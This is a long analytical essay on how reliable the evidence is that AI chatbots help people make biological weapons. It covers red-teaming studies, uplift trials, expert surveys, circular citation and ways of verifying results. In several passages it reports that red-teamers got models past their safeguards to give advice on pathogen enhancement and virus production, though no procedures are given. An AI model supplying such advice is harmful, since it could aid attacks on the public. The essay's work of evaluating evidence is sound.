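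Chemjobber objected that non-scientists are easy to fool and that a would-be attacker would learn more from a university library. The objection is fair because the DNA was harmless without skilled laboratory work. The demonstration showed that the materials were easy to buy, but the buyer was an MIT professor, and a supplier might have treated an unknown customer differently. In 2026 Hersman and Nelson retold the story as a sign of how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers to engineering bioweapons, but a box of unassembled DNA is not enough to show that.

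The fullest public account of the work behind the briefing is *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December. Casagrande does not mention the test tubes in it. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and they answered some critical ones accurately nearly every time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse.

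Casagrande gave no scores or sample questions. "At least sometimes" could mean one correct answer in ten, and a novice would not know which answer to trust. He also acknowledged that the exercise could not show whether a search engine or a library would have worked just as well.

For that comparison he pointed to RAND's trial, in which Gryphon had taken part. He wrote that teams with a language model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side, and called the finding preliminary. RAND published the trial seven weeks later, and the result was less alarming than the version the senators had received. Teams with a model scored slightly lower overall than teams without one. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter summary, noted that the models' troubling answers often mirrored what was already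 online.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Senate a similar warning in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which found that AI could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. He gave the senators only what he called a very coarse summary and offered them private briefings. He said that the officials he had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Reuters reported alarm among senators of both parties.

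The next day Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which remains the main public record of the study. It says that experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the usual monitoring, but not who they were, how many took part or how the model scored. Anthropic thought that AI could already speed up a malicious user's work compared with the internet alone, though probably only slightly. It still wanted to run an experiment comparing the model with a search engine, so this early claim of uplift was a judgement rather than a measurement. Gryphon had begun working with AI developers that February, at Anthropic's request, and the study and the White House briefing probably drew on much of the same work.

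Amodei's forecast covered the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. It looks too strong for the start of that period, given how little AI helped the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. No comparable trial covers the rest of the period.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises interviews that several red-teamers gave to the New York Times. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had told him how to make a pathogen harder to treat and had suggested a weak point in a transport system. This is good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail, but readers cannot tell whether the advice would have worked. Companies' own summaries can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* describes the red-teamers' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "mixed", which could mean an even split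 or one dissenter.

### Can practical skill be put into words?

Much of the disagreement among experts is about tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a task and find hard to explain. If making a pathogen depends on such knowledge, a chatbot can give only limited help because it communicates in words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on this argument. RAND released their working paper in June 2025 and the final version that December.

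Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials or carrying out a procedure, and argue that people can describe each one in words. A model that has learned these descriptions can pass them on. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that under their definition, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as anyone expresses it.

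Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned from the internet, and his notes describe how he chose between methods and dealt with unexpected problems. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses.

They then asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

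This conclusion is far more alarming than that of RAND's 2024 trial. Brent and McKelvey used newer models, but their study, unlike the trial, had no comparison group, and nobody tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Their dialogues are therefore evidence of what models can explain, but they do not measure uplift. The two RAND publications can both be right, because a model may give accurate guidance that a determined person could also have found elsewhere.

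The Norwegian case fits that possibility rather well. A man without training learned difficult practical work from written sources, which counts against treating tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier. But he did it without a chatbot, so the case does not show how much AI adds. It is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to have left detailed notes.

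Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that tacit knowledge includes more than tips nobody has written down yet. Some of it is unconscious, so a skilled person may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. Some is held by a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet factory that took five years to produce a biological weapon despite receiving detailed protocols and samples. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the original designers came to work with them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site.

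The factory case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough for industrial production. It is weaker evidence about a small group that wants a small quantity. The factory's staff also could not send a model photographs of a failed experiment and get an answer in seconds. Active Site's trial is more relevant to AI-enabled risk, and its results support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, since many novices could not spot the models' mistakes.

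### Experts or novices

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, holds that AI amplifies existing expertise, so a chatbot may make a trained virologist faster or more ambitious but still leaves a novice unable to do the work. Lentzos takes the dangers of AI seriously, and co-wrote a paper warning drug-discovery companies, whose scientists are specialists, that others could misuse their software (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

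Casagrande and Amodei were more worried about people without scientific training than about people with it. Casagrande wrote that models could help those with little scientific background choose, obtain and work with a pathogen. Brent and McKelvey expect models to help both groups.

Others think mid-tier actors pose the main danger. In a January 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the field had focused too much on novices and too little on this group. The interview's introduction nevertheless describes the reassurance offered by the need for tacit knowledge as "crumbling", largely because of models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

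The trials so far support Lentzos on laboratory work, where novices gained little, but not on written questions, where they gained a great deal. They have not tested the other half of the claim, that trained people gain more in the laboratory. The answer may also change as models improve, because experts' advantage comes partly from recognising bad advice, which better models would give less often. Experts' manual skill would still matter.

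### Surveys and panels with published methods

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation consulted a wider group of experts for a year-long study of AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The report, *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), is dated September 2025, but the centre posted it in January 2026. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions and discussed the findings at a workshop. Between 29 and 53 people answered each core question on biology.

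The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected people with existing expertise and resources to gain most, and thought that a lack of hands-on skill would remain a serious obstacle for novices. In biology, the study found the greatest uplift for state programmes and for scientists who lack only knowledge of weaponisation. Many of the experts interviewed also thought that risk analysts expect too much innovation from attackers, who usually prefer methods they know.

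Bajema and Zarka publish much more about their method than Anthropic did in 2023, but they do not name the respondents. They mostly report results as "most" or "a majority", without percentages. If 60% of 40 people agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even in a random sample, and this sample was not random. The researchers deliberately favoured experts who advise or support government decision-makers. These experts know what officials need, but the survey partly repeats the views of advisers whom governments already consult.

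The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, discloses more about its experts. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the report of a temporary working group that began work in January 2025. Its annexes contain the group's instructions and list all 15 members and 14 invited speakers with their affiliations. The lists show that Google DeepMind and the company Chemical.AI each supplied a member and a speaker. The group also explains how it used Claude to help draft the text.

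This disclosure lets readers take the companies' interests into account, but it doesn't remove them. The list of speakers does not record what each person said or where they disagreed, even though the group calls their perspectives the main foundation for its recommendations. The group's conclusions are about chemistry, so they are not direct evidence about biological weapons. The useful part for biology is how the group documented who took part.

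A roundtable in Washington in June 2025 was much less open. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), it brought together more than 50 experts, including officials from the US biotechnology commission and staff from two congressional offices. The published account attributes views to "participants" or "several attendees" and names hardly any of them. This may have let people speak more freely, but readers cannot tell how many people "several" refers to, or whether they came from the same company or from different fields.

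The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, co-hosted and funded the event, and one of its staff wrote a background paper on how to frame the risks. Some participants stressed the limits of AI in the laboratory, and the report warns against overconfidence in either direction, but the paper's framing may still have influenced what the group spent its time on.

| Source | Experts | Names published | Organiser or funder |
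|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 study | Number not given | No | Anthropic |
| Washington roundtable | More than 50 | Very few | Federation of American Scientists; Future of Life Institute |
| Vienna survey | 29 to 53 per core biology question | No | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| OPCW working group | 15 members and 14 speakers | Yes, with affiliations | OPCW; European Union and United States |

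Officials also take part in crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists, who had to respond to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they provide no evidence about how likely the event is, because the scenario assumes that it has happened. Officials who have spent hours responding to it may still come away thinking it more probable.

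### Who the experts work for

Few people know about both dangerous pathogens and AI, so the same people appear in several roles. Esvelt, who supplied the White House test tubes, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He also co-founded SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, and worked with Anthropic on evaluations through MIT, according to the acknowledgements in his paper *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). An official could encounter his views through a university, a testing organisation and a newspaper without realising that they came from one person.

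People also move between the groups that produce evidence and those that assess it. After his interview, Moulange went on secondment to the British government. Andrew Weber had reviewed Anthropic's misuse report before he commented on it to Volz. Sceptics also have ties to industry. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and a co-founder of Cohere both worked on the review by Peppin and colleagues.

None of this means that these people are wrong or say what their funders want. Weber is a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks and Natasha Bajema used to direct a research programme there, yet the Vienna study she led reached a much less alarming conclusion than his. Selection is probably the more common problem. A company hires red-teamers who think the work is worth doing, and people who think the subject is exaggerated have less reason to accept. Weapons specialists may lean the other way, because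 they know the history of failed programmes well but may rarely use the newest models.

The US government now has fewer specialists of its own who can question what outsiders tell it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived during an Ebola outbreak that spring, and that the National Security Council's health security unit had shut. With fewer specialists, officials depend more on companies and outside experts and are less able to notice a weak argument.

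### Where no experiment is possible

Governments have to rely partly on expert judgement because the most direct experiments are off limits. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties also stays confidential. Even after a perfect trial with a harmless virus, someone would have to judge how much harder a dangerous one would be to work with, whether a novice could obtain the materials, and whether anyone able to do all this would want to. Experts also have to choose the proxy tasks and write the marking schemes, so even the design of an experiment depends on their judgement.

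Expert judgement can be partly tested against evidence. The specialists and forecasters who predicted the results of Active Site's trial overestimated how well novices would do overall, and overestimated the help from AI even more. One trial cannot show that experts always exaggerate the risk, and these forecasts concerned the models of mid-2025. But the forecasts were numerical, so they could be checked against the results, which is rarely possible with a private briefing or a workshop where "participants broadly agreed".

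## When several sources are really one

The same specialists often advise governments, write benchmarks and test models for companies, and their documents often cite one another. Some critics therefore say the evidence is circular, because official reports rely on developers and developers rely on official bodies. This criticism combines three kinds of dependence that have different effects.

When many documents cite one study, the repetition adds no evidence, but it doesn't weaken the study. Testers who work separately may still share a benchmark, contractor or participants, and a flaw in any shared input can mislead all of them. Citations are circular only when document A cites document B for a claim that B took from A, and the claim may have no other support.

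### What a repeated finding is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices substantial help, which is odds of 1 to 9. The official reads a report that would be three times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. This triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second independent report of the same strength raises the probability to 50%, and a third to 75%.

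But if all three reports describe one trial, the official has learned only one result, and the probability should stay at 25%. Anyone who counts the reports separately will be three times as confident as they should be.

When the reports share inputs, the probability falls in between. If the later two reports overlap with the earliest so much that each multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the probability comes to about 43%. Nobody can measure the overlap that exactly, so a reader has to judge it from who did the work and what they used.

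Someone who repeats a finding can add evidence for it by checking it first. Suppose an official report would cite 90% of sound trials and 60% of unsound ones. A citation in the report then multiplies the odds that a trial is sound by 1.5. A journalist who repeats whatever the report contains adds no further evidence, because they would repeat its unsound findings as readily as its sound ones.

### From one trial to "controlled studies"

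In May 2025 Anthropic reported that contractors using Claude Opus 4 had written much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than contractors with only the internet. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called this trial a "real-world uplift study". They seem to have used "real-world" to mean that people took part. Some readers will imagine laboratory work, but nobody in the trial handled any materials.

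Later in the same section, Bengio and colleagues write that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone. They cite three sources for this, but only the Claude Opus 4 card appears among the uplift studies they describe elsewhere in the section, so "studies" seems to refer to a single trial, Anthropic's.

Aryamehr Fattahi summarised the report for the think tank BISI the day after it came out. The brief leaves out the trial's result and reports only the companies' decision to add safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that their models would help novices. It does not name the companies in that passage or mention that OpenAI called its step precautionary. It also repeats that o3 outperformed 94% of experts, without naming the test.

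The opening summary of Fattahi's brief also drops the word "high" from another figure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the best specialised biological tools had "high misuse potential". The summary says that 23% had "misuse potential", which implies that the other 77% had none. The body of the brief includes "high", but busy officials may read only the summary.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference, also cite the International AI Safety Report several times. But they cite a different source for their warning about biological misuse, a statement that an international group of experts issued in London in April. They treat model tests, incident records and expert judgement as different perspectives that all indicate rising risk. The experts in London had probably read many of the same system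 cards, so their judgement may be less independent of the model tests than that treatment suggests.

Later sources in this chain repeat earlier ones, but the evidence is not circular. Anthropic's result came from Deloitte's scores for the participants' plans, months before Bengio and colleagues cited it, and did not depend on anything they wrote. The claim that spread furthest was that companies could not rule out a danger, which gives less information about the models than the trial did.

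### Between the British institute and the developers

Circular sourcing could arise more easily between the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the companies whose models it tests. AISI gives a company its findings before a release, and the company then decides on safeguards and writes a system card. The International AI Safety Report, for which AISI provides part of the secretariat, cites the card. If the company added safeguards because of AISI's private concerns, British ministers could read about those safeguards and think the company had independently confirmed what their own institute was telling them.

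The public documents do not show AISI's results passing into system cards and then back into official reports, although that route is plausible. The biology section of the International AI Safety Report cites no AISI publication, and AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report does not use developers' figures on biology. None of the seven sets of biological results that Anthropic weighed for Claude Opus 4 came from AISI.

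Private exchanges are harder to assess. AISI shares unpublished findings with companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company's published judgement already reflects AISI's view. They therefore can't rule out circular sourcing that the references don't show.

SecureBio helped make the Virology Capabilities Test, tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, worked with Scale AI to run the 2026 trial of novices, and co-wrote AISI's paper on rebuilding biological design tools. A company's system card, a research trial and a government paper may therefore all include work by SecureBio.

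This does not make the work unreliable, and SecureBio publishes more about its methods than AISI or most companies do. But if the virology test's answer key favoured textbook answers over what works in a laboratory, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all look better than they are, and testing more models would not reveal the mistake.

### How a newspaper article became an OECD incident

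The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. In April 2026 it added an entry titled *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, which readers could easily mistake for an OECD finding.

The entry's material comes from Dance's New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which is about specialists who test chatbots. AI companies had hired some of them to look for dangerous answers. Several people gave the newspaper a total of more than a dozen transcripts. Kevin Esvelt supplied several, and an anonymous scientist provided an 8,000-word answer about making a virus. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

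Other outlets retold the New York Times story. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* credits the newspaper in its headline, so readers can see that it is not a separate investigation. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an August article for a research network on extremism, also names the newspaper at the start.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's software collects groups of news articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another language model writes the title and summary from the three top-ranked articles, which come from different outlets. All three outlets may be retelling one newspaper's story, so the articles are not necessarily independent sources.

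The resulting entry is more alarming than the article.

| Subject | The New York Times | The OECD entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | The 8,000-word answer was not entirely accurate; the companies said the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm | "Actionable, detailed plans" |
| What the experts did | Seven read the transcripts, and some found parts of them realistic or useful to skilled people | The outputs "have been tested and shared with experts" |
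| An arrest in India | Police accused a doctor of trying to extract a toxin for an attack, and an investigator said he had consulted AI | "Realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm" |
| Reasons for doubt | Chatbots gave novices little help with the full range of work needed to make a virus; most experts think a major catastrophe unlikely | None |

The monitor defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. Nobody in the newspaper article died or fell ill because of a chatbot's advice, and the police arrested the doctor before any attack. "Hazard" would fit better, but the monitor labels the entry an "incident" and lists death as the type of harm.

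If the OECD was still using the models named in its methodology, it used OpenAI's software to classify and summarise a story about OpenAI's chatbot, though the result evidently did not favour the company.

The OECD warns readers in a notice on the entry not to report it as the organisation's official view, and says on its methodology page that nobody independently verifies the information. An official who wrote "the OECD found" would be ignoring both warnings.

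A similar entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), followed in July. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and according to its methodology, it may wrongly list later coverage as a separate event. The July entry probably contains something new, because it mentions that OpenAI suspended some accounts and the April entry does not. But anyone counting the entries would need to check how much they overlap.

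Official readers do see the counts. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report about 4,600 incidents and hazards in the monitor for 2025, and more than that for the first eight months of 2026, when both biology entries appeared. They take the records as evidence that risks are turning into "recurring real-world harms". Two entries hardly affect a total that large, but frequent misclassification would. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in a footnote that media coverage and automatic sorting can distort the totals, and they do not use the totals to argue that biological attacks are becoming more common.

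This chain is also repetition. None of the scientists relied on the OECD for what they told the newspaper. The article does have a problem of shared inputs, because Esvelt has ties to the transcripts, the test tubes taken to the White House in 2023 and the 94% result, which readers encounter as separate reasons for concern.

### Following the footnotes in 2023

The charge of circular evidence predates most of the evidence. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) followed the citations on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. This policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn asked whether any of its sources showed that language models gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them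 from making a weapon.

The policy paper cited an Anthropic blog post about its red-teaming and a newspaper report of Senate testimony by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, but both described the same unpublished study. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence cited but still gave them little weight, because nobody outside the company could see the data.

Other citations led to a 2023 study in which Soice and colleagues had students question chatbots about causing a pandemic. The policy paper cited the study directly. It also cited a theoretical essay that used the study to support one of its four arguments about language models, and a statement from a biosecurity meeting that cited the study. The essay left open whether chatbots taught people more than search engines did. All three references led to the same experiment, which had no group working without a chatbot.

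1a3orn also traced the funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned about risks from AI, had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, as well as the essay's author and the group behind the meeting. 1a3orn suggested that the funder had either overlooked the missing control group or wanted something "good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote", and thought the truth might lie between the two.

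Those who replied conceded much of the criticism of the evidence. A co-author of a later SecureBio study agreed that a group using only a search engine, which that study also lacked, would have made it substantially more rigorous, and accepted that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk. According to the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, a co-author of the policy paper thought the criticism of the biological literature was valid.

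Other replies found weaknesses in the essay. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky, and 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. The SecureBio co-author argued that future models would work like cheap tutors, so it would matter less that the facts are already in textbooks. Although the essay was about sources that only appear to be independent, 1a3orn had also treated praise from four AI policy specialists as a sign that the paper was widely respected, when all four were its co-authors.

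The funding argument is the weakest part. 1a3orn cited a paper for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon, and one commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded its author's institute. A shared funder is a reason to look for a bias in which studies get done, but it does not show that anyone decided the results in advance.

Secrecy caused a more difficult disagreement. A SecureBio employee wrote that people in the field often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public papers do not fully explain their views, but added that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that organisations seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay trusted critics to work with them.

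1a3orn was right about the citations. They show repetition and a shared funder, but they are not circular. They all lead back to the student experiment, which did not depend on the papers that cited it. But 1a3orn's conclusion that the field had no useful experiments is out of date. The 2026 trial by SecureBio and Scale AI made the comparison with the internet that 1a3orn had asked for and found a large gain.

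### One informant in Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Silberman-Robb Commission's official inquiry, *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), found that almost all of the agencies' information about these laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it.

Curveball was an Iraqi who had sought asylum in Germany. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how German intelligence interviewed him and shared its reports with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, and his words were translated into German and then back into English before the Americans analysed them. Only one American official met him before the war.

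Over about 20 months, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from this one source. The commission noted that a "daily drumbeat" of reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same person.

The wording also became firmer. In December 2000, analysts wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. By October 2002, the agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, although Curveball was still the main source on the mobile laboratories.

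The agencies thought three other informants had supported Curveball's account, with one report each. The Pentagon's intelligence staff had already declared one of them a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report. Another took back his story after the invasion. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who did not know of the doubts about Curveball, told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated the account.

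Part of the case became circular. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence staff saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether Curveball was reliable. The analysts trusted him partly because his story fitted what they already believed. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball picked out parts in photographs that were like those he had described. The CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

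The evidence on AI is better than Curveball's. Nobody has accused Anthropic, AISI or SecureBio of inventing results, and researchers can run another trial with a different model and different participants, whereas the CIA could not question Curveball directly. Anthropic's card also gives margins of error, so readers can see how uncertain its result is. The findings most like Curveball's claims are those whose details nobody outside those organisations has seen, such as Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming study and AISI's statement that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. If either is wrong, the people who repeat it have no way to tell.

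The commission also found that analysts had shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Developers do something similar when they add safeguards because they cannot rule out a danger. This is a reasonable policy for them, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than an unnecessary war. But a later reader who takes the decision as evidence that the danger is real repeats the analysts' mistake.

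### How far the charge holds

Repeating a source does little harm when the writer names it. *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a commentary by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, discusses how rivalry between the United States and China could increase the danger of biological weapons. Paxton relies on Anthropic's published misuse cases and on a Google report about one user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. He names both companies, so readers who doubt Anthropic's cases know which part of the argument to discount. His call for action applies only if the companies' reports are correct.

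Google's report also adds a little new evidence, because Google and Anthropic see different users. A single attempt does not show how common such attempts are or whether the guide would have worked.

Sources that share inputs can still produce different answers. Gryphon Scientific took part in RAND's 2024 trial while also testing models for Anthropic, and its founder was warning the government about chatbots. RAND still found no significant effect. If Gryphon's views had determined the result, it would probably have been more alarming.

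Some of the agreement between studies is probably real. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, AISI's trial of written protocols, and the SecureBio and Scale AI trial, people with AI did much better than people with only the internet. Different organisations ran the three trials, with different tasks and apparently different participants. But some participants in the SecureBio and Scale AI trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic tested, and AISI has published too little for outsiders to look for other connections. Amazon's larger planning trial, however, found little sign of uplift in biology.

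An official who has read the Claude Opus 4 card, the International AI Safety Report and Fattahi's brief has evidence from one positive trial. Replacing the last two with AISI's results and the SecureBio and Scale AI paper would bring the count closer to three, all of them about work on paper or at a computer.

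## How outsiders could check the evidence

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep parts of their biological testing secret, but each reason applies only to certain details. Outsiders could check the rest, and a smaller group of vetted people could check everything.

### What each reason for secrecy covers

Information hazards are the most serious reason for withholding evidence. They include transcripts of dangerous advice and marking schemes that list what a workable plan must contain. Testers can't take such material back after publishing it, so they are right to be cautious when unsure. Even a number can be sensitive if it shows which step of the work a model helps with most. But sample sizes and overall success rates carry no such risk.

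Secrecy laws restrict publication more than treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which mostly limit what researchers may do and have little bearing on which statistics they may publish. If specialists with security clearances mark a model's answers against classified facts, they cannot publish the marking scheme, but they could usually report how many answers they marked and how often two markers agreed.

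Test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them. This justifies hiding even harmless questions while a test is in use, but not hiding the experts' scores or retired questions.

Companies also have commercial secrets, such as their training methods. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists three other reasons a developer may keep quiet: damage to its reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors will disclose less. These reasons don't justify a company's silence, though liability is a harder case because Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

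| Reason for secrecy | What it can justify hiding | What testers can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | Transcripts, detailed marking schemes, results for particular dangerous steps | Number of participants, overall scores for each group, error ranges |
| Secrecy law | Classified facts and marking based on them | Number of markers and how often they agreed |
| Protecting test questions | Questions in use and their answers | Number and type of questions, the experts' scores, retired or harmless examples |
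| Commercial secrets | Training methods and plans for unreleased products | The model version once it is on sale, whether safeguards were on, who paid for the test |

AISI's statement that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" would be true whether the model helped a lot or had no measurable effect. Outsiders need harmless details, such as group sizes and success counts, to tell which. Suppose 40 people had the model and 40 did not. If 20 succeeded with it and four without it, the gain would be 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. If five succeeded with it and four without it, the gain would be 2.5 points, with a margin of about 14, which would not be evidence of uplift.

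Testers leave out details like these even when nothing dangerous is at stake. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none. For 98% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score.

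Developers could also publish more of their reasoning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make each developer list the assumptions behind its tests and defend them to outside experts. One assumption is that anyone able to do the dangerous task would also succeed at the proxy task. If an attacker could take a different route, failure at the proxy task would be weak evidence of safety. The paper also proposes halting development where a developer can't justify its assumptions, but publishing the list would be useful even without that far more drastic step. For instance, Anthropic's judgement that an uplift of 2.8 times is acceptable depends on a risk model that readers have not seen.

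### Disclosure in tiers

Kolt and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. Only governments would learn how a developer built its model, including which biological data it used in training. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive the methods and results of biological risk tests. The information would include the size and skills of the testing team, how much the model improved on methods without AI, and records of misuse. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. The experts would need to store the material securely.

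The framework has no tier for the public, so even the size of a testing team would be disclosed only to vetted readers. Three of its ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind, and two others, Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink, have helped produce the evidence on biological risk. People who run the tests therefore helped design the rules on who should see the results.

Without a public tier, everyone else has to trust the vetted experts, who may come from the same small field as the testers. It would be easier to trust the experts if they were free to say publicly that they disagreed with a company's conclusion, even when they could not publish their reasons.

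### Repeating trials and registering them in advance

Vetted outsiders could examine the underlying evidence as well as read reports. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, lets researchers request a platform's data if they show that they need it, and suggests secure "data vaults" for sensitive material. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for people who evaluate AI, with security checks, limits on copying and penalties for leaks.

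For a trial like Anthropic's planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, a visiting team could rerun the analysis from the raw scores to catch statistical mistakes. It could also have new markers score a sample of the plans to find out whether the original markers had been too generous. Neither check would show whether the result was due to chance, because the participants would be the same. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with new participants to test that, and Anthropic would have to keep the same version of the model available.

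Registration in advance addresses a different problem, unpublished results. Researchers deposit a dated plan that gives the main outcome they will measure, the number of participants and the planned analysis. If they publish nothing, readers can tell from the plan that a trial is missing. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring registration for clinical trials because drug companies had left some unfavourable trials unpublished.

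Active Site registered its laboratory trial, but AI companies seldom register theirs. If a plan contains dangerous details, a government institute could keep it sealed and publicly list only its title, date and size. Registration mainly helps prevent selective reporting, since a registered trial can still be badly designed or too small.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. At present, outside evaluators work largely on the developers' terms. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that companies have restricted evaluators' access to models and given them very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees, but tensions soon arose over what these evaluators could publish.

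Kalkar and colleagues welcome the idea of licensed verifiers but think enthusiasm for it is growing faster than the work on its design. In their proposal, a verifier would record a plan before testing, stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs. A separate oversight body would decide whether the verifier's requests for information were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with the company. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings. The public would get a statement of what the verifier had assessed, the overall result and its limits.

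If a company still withheld something, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Companies then couldn't pass a test by hiding evidence that would make them fail. The verifier would also have to explain what was missing, which would make its report easier to interpret than a developer's announcement that it "could not rule out" a danger.

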